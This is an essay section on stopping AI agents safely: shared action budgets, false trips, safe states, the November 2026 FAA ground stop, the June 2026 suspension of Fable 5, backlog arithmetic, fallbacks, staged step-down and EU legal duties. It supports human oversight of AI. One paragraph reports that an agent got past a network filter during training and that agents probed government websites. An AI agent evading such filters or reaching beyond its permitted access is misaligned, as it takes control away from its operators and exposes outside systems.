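Limits reduce the speed that makes agents worth using. Under the shared budget in the example, each of the 1,200 agents could act only once every six minutes on average. That would severely restrict them if each normally needed 10 actions a minute, but would not slow them if the whole group normally took 150 a minute. An operator can set the budget somewhat above ordinary use and apply it only to actions with outside effects, leaving reading and planning unlimited. Monitoring also uses computing power and energy. Xing and Lin suggest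 adjusting safety checks to the current level of risk, which saves money but adds another judgement that can be wrong.

False trips are a more serious objection because they could become routine. An owner whose agents stop every hour will be tempted to switch the breaker off. Raising the threshold helps, as it did in the simulation. A halt could also trap investors when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than if they had held the shares. With the freeze and limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the other traders in the model already knew that value, and in a real market they would first have to work it out.

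The hardest objection is that competitors may not stop. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose customers to careless ones. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but customers will pay extra only if they can judge the risk, which is often hard to estimate in advance.

Limits are more reliable when they are built into something that all competitors have to use. When an exchange halts a share, no trader gains by ignoring the halt, and every broker with direct access to American markets has to check its orders before sending them. Payment networks and cloud companies could set similar limits for the agents that use them. Agents could still avoid these limits if they can switch to a provider without them, as trading on crypto venues in October 2025 showed. To cover those agents, governments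 would have to agree on common rules, or the services that agents act on, such as banks and shops, would have to limit the requests they accept from any agent.

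## Keeping essential services running when an AI system is cut off

Stopping an AI agent also stops the useful work it was doing. An online shop may lose some sales until the agent is running again, but an ambulance service that uses AI to sort emergency calls will keep getting calls while the AI is off. Whoever installs a breaker in such a service has to plan how the work will continue after the breaker trips.

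### What a safe state is

A system is in a safe state when people can leave it alone without causing harm. A stock exchange can stay closed for some hours before missed payments become a problem. An aircraft reaches a safe state only when it lands. A hospital with patients in intensive care has no safe state. A grid control room has none either, because supply has to match demand every second.

A service often needs a reserve to stay safe when its AI system is cut off. If the software that runs a town's water pumps stops while the water tower holds six hours' supply, staff have six hours to start running the pumps by hand. Whether a system can stop safely depends more on its job than on the AI model. A model that drafts replies to complaints can stop at any moment, but the same model can't safely stop sorting emergency calls until someone else takes over.

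An air traffic ground stop holds aircraft at their departure airports, where they are safe, while controllers keep guiding those already in the air. Operators of AI agents could similarly refuse new tasks but let agents finish any step that would do harm if left half done. If operators no longer trust the agents with those steps, people have to finish them.

### The American ground stop of 13 November 2026

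At 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November 2026, radar and communications became unstable at the centres that guide high-altitude flights across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., according to Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*. Other reports put the stop at about four or about five hours.

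Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the cause that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave to Congress. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecoms network, had failed to install a new device in Arkansas on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which then spread through the network. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* gives Bedford's figure of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Like the retries that overload cloud services, these attempts used up capacity the network needed for its normal work.

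L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise says the new device it sold worked as configured. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA's analysis is still preliminary. The day after the stop, Bedford said there was no evidence of an AI-related problem.

More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the trouble began. Controllers had radar and radio only intermittently, but they had several fallbacks. Under FAA rules, when radar is unreliable, controllers assign aircraft different altitudes or space them using time, distance and pilots' position reports. A pilot flying on instruments who loses radio contact must follow the last route that controllers cleared, so controllers know where the aircraft is going. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system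 that works without help from the ground. Officials have not said which fallbacks controllers used, so the event is stronger evidence for having several fallbacks than for relying on any particular one.

The ground stop also made the fallbacks easier to use. Skip Bailey, who teaches aviation at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said its purpose was to avoid putting more aircraft into a system that already had a problem. Without reliable radar, controllers have to do more work and leave larger gaps between planes, so they can handle fewer of them. Most manual fallbacks also handle less than the normal system, so a service should usually cut its intake when it switches to one.

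The disruption lasted much longer than the stop. Airlines had planned about 11,000 departures after 4 p.m., carrying more than 1.5 million passengers, and had cancelled nearly 10,000 flights by 11:30 p.m. They cancelled more than 4,000 others by Saturday morning, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). Bedford expected schedules to recover by Sunday evening, about two days after the stop, which lasted less than five hours.

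### How a backlog outlasts the cut-off

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases an hour, day and night, and an AI system handles them. If someone cuts the system off, staff can handle 150 an hour by hand, so 850 more cases wait each hour. After four hours, 3,400 are waiting. The restored system handles 1,200 an hour, but 1,000 of those are new, so the backlog shrinks by only 200 an hour and takes 17 hours to clear. In general,

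time to clear = length of cut-off × (arrivals − cases handled by hand) / (restored capacity − arrivals),

with all three rates measured per hour. Spare capacity matters most here. If the restored system could handle 1,400 cases an hour, the backlog would clear in 8.5 hours. If it could handle only 1,050, clearing it would take 68. Doubling the manual capacity to 300 would help much less, reducing the 17 hours to 14.

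Manual capacity matters more for urgent cases than for others. If a service receives 1,000 cases an hour and 100 are urgent, staff who can handle 150 an hour without the AI system can deal with all the urgent cases and 50 others. But someone has to pick out the urgent ones, and if the AI system normally does that, the staff may spend much of their time sorting.

The formula leaves out mistakes made before the cut-off. If the system was faulty for two hours before anyone stopped it, 2,000 finished cases may need to be redone, which adds 10 hours. Airlines also have many aircraft and crews in the wrong cities after a ground stop.

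### When AI companies withdrew their models

The clearest real test came in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m., programs that called either model received an error message pointing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

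The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can limit a cut-off to certain users only if it can tell them apart from the rest, so a provider that wants to keep hospitals connected during a suspension has to know beforehand which customers are hospitals.

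The need for the order is disputed. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge.

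The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days. During the suspension, The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool and customer-facing service that called the models and check where each would send its requests instead. It warned that companies might experience interruptions but didn't name any that had. No one seems to have published how many services stopped, or how many customers switched to Opus 4.8, went to a competitor or waited.

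The suspension was probably a mild test. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and most of its users had been using something else the week before. Losing a model after two years of use would be much harder to cope with. If the office in the example lost its AI system for 18 days and had only its manual fallback, it would end up with a backlog of about 367,000 cases, which would take another 76 days to clear. With an older model that handled 900 cases an hour, the backlog would be about 43,000 cases and take 9 days to clear. For a long withdrawal, a service needs a substitute that can handle most of the workload.

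OpenAI's pause in September 2026 provides even less evidence about users. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running a finished model. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got past a network filter during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Press reports treated it mainly as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether any customer lost a service. Training can usually be stopped safely, because engineers can save a half-trained model and continue later, so even an expensive pause is little evidence of how a hospital or a bank would cope.

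### A fallback that doesn't fail with the original

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, failed for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's incident report, new monitoring software had overloaded the system that controls its clusters of computers. Engineers identified the problem within minutes, but they needed the overloaded control system to remove the software. Products built on OpenAI's models were left without a model unless their owners had another supplier. The report covers only OpenAI's own services, so it doesn't show how many of these products failed or what their users did.

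Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June 2026 because the government's order didn't cover it. It would have been useless in an outage like OpenAI's, because it ran on the same company's service as Fable 5. To protect against both kinds of failure, a company needs a second supplier or a way to work without AI. It also has to test the switch to its fallback, because a programmer can use an error message that names another model, but a program that can't act on the message will stop.

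The FAA's backup lines had a similar weakness. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* says controllers at 17 of 22 regional centres reported intermittent signals that at times affected both their primary and backup lines. Less than two months earlier, on 21 September, the main data link to the Philadelphia facility failed, as did the backup, which a construction crew had cut. The failures halted flights into New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Washington for eight hours.

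Even a small overlap between the failures of the original system and those of its fallback removes most of the protection. Suppose each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If one in ten failures of the original also disables the fallback, both fail on the same day about once in two and a half years.

### Keeping the manual skill

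A manual fallback also needs people who can still do the work. Every FAA air traffic facility must have a contingency plan and practise it at least once a year. Offices that adopt AI may have no such routine, and the people who remember the old method gradually leave.

Staff who stay may also lose skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a hospital that plans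 to rely on its doctors when an AI system is cut off should expect them to do somewhat worse than they did before it introduced the system.

Regular practice causes little disruption if the service chooses a quiet time. If the office cuts off its AI system for one hour on a night when only 600 cases an hour arrive, staff might handle 150, and the restored system would clear the other 450 in 45 minutes. The same exercise at the normal rate of 1,000 an hour would leave a backlog for more than four hours. But exercises held only at quiet times don't test whether staff can cope with a full load, so the office should sometimes practise on an ordinary day.

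### Stepping down before switching off

An operator who suspects a fault can cut back an AI system in stages. The operator can first require a person to approve each of the system's actions. If that isn't enough, the operator can limit the system to giving advice while staff do the work themselves, and then switch it off. Suppose the office has 50 staff. Each needs 4 minutes to check and approve a case that the system has prepared, 10 minutes to handle one with its advice, and 20 minutes to handle one without it.

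| What the AI system does | Cases handled per hour | Waiting after four hours | Time to clear after full restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts after a person approves | 750 | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| Gives advice only | 300 | 2,800 | 14 hours |
| Nothing | 150 | 3,400 | 17 hours |

The approval step is a small enough burden to use on a weak suspicion. But it protects only against faults that people can spot in four minutes, and staff facing a growing queue will be tempted to approve everything. It also doesn't help when the system is unavailable, as Fable 5 was.

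The operator can restore service by reversing the same steps. After the cloud outages of 2025, engineers had to readmit work gradually, and Anthropic also brought its models back in stages. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, several days before Fable 5 returned worldwide. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

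### Legal duties to be able to stop

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can bring them to "a halt in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Organisations that use these systems must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee them, and must suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk. High-risk uses include sorting emergency calls, deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and performing safety functions in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

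These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses just mentioned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The AI Act covers stopping a system in much more detail than what happens next. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't generally require a hospital to show that it could keep working without its AI system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires more of banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms. They must have plans for continuing without their computer systems, and test them at least once a year for systems that support critical or important functions. They also need a tested plan for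 leaving any outside technology supplier that supports such a function. An AI model that a bank rents from another company would normally fall under these rules.

DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. That helps if a bank and its supplier end their contract, but it could not have delayed the American order of June 2026, which took effect immediately. A bank's exit plan therefore also has to work without notice.

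### Whether anyone will use the switch

A cut-off can limit accidents only if managers are willing to use it. Suppose stopping an AI system costs €1 million in lost service, and a serious fault would cost €20 million if the system kept running. A manager who compares only these costs should stop the system when the chance of such a fault is above 5%. If she estimates from the warning signs that the chance is 2%, she will let it run. A real manager may wait even longer, because everyone sees the cost of stopping and she can't prove that it prevented an accident.

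If a good fallback reduces the cost of stopping to €200,000, the manager should stop the system whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 1%. So preparing a fallback also makes the breaker more sensitive, even if nobody changes its threshold.

The November ground stop shows that officials will sometimes accept enormous disruption. But it was only the third nationwide ground stop this century, and the FAA can't lose customers to competitors the way an AI company or a bank can.

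Grid operators deal with this reluctance by paying some users in advance to accept being cut off. The French and Italian industrial users who lost power in January 2021 had agreed to this by contract. If a factory loses €200,000 each time it is cut off and receives €50,000 a year, it comes out ahead as long as cuts happen less than once every four years. The two sides agree on the payment when they sign the contract, so a relay can cut the power in an emergency without anyone having to argue about compensation first.

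AI providers could offer a similar discount to customers who agree to lose service without notice. Companies whose work can wait would have a reason to accept, and ambulance services could pay full price to be cut off last. The provider would then know which customers can safely lose service, and could stop some agents early with little fear of the consequences. There may not be enough volunteers, though. In January 2021, the contracts covered less than a third of the shortage.

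The comparison with electricity works best when a provider is short of computing capacity or wants to slow agents down as a precaution. In a power shortage, cutting off any large user helps the rest. But if the AI model is faulty, every customer has to stop using it, including those who paid for priority. An ambulance service would then need people who can sort calls without the model.
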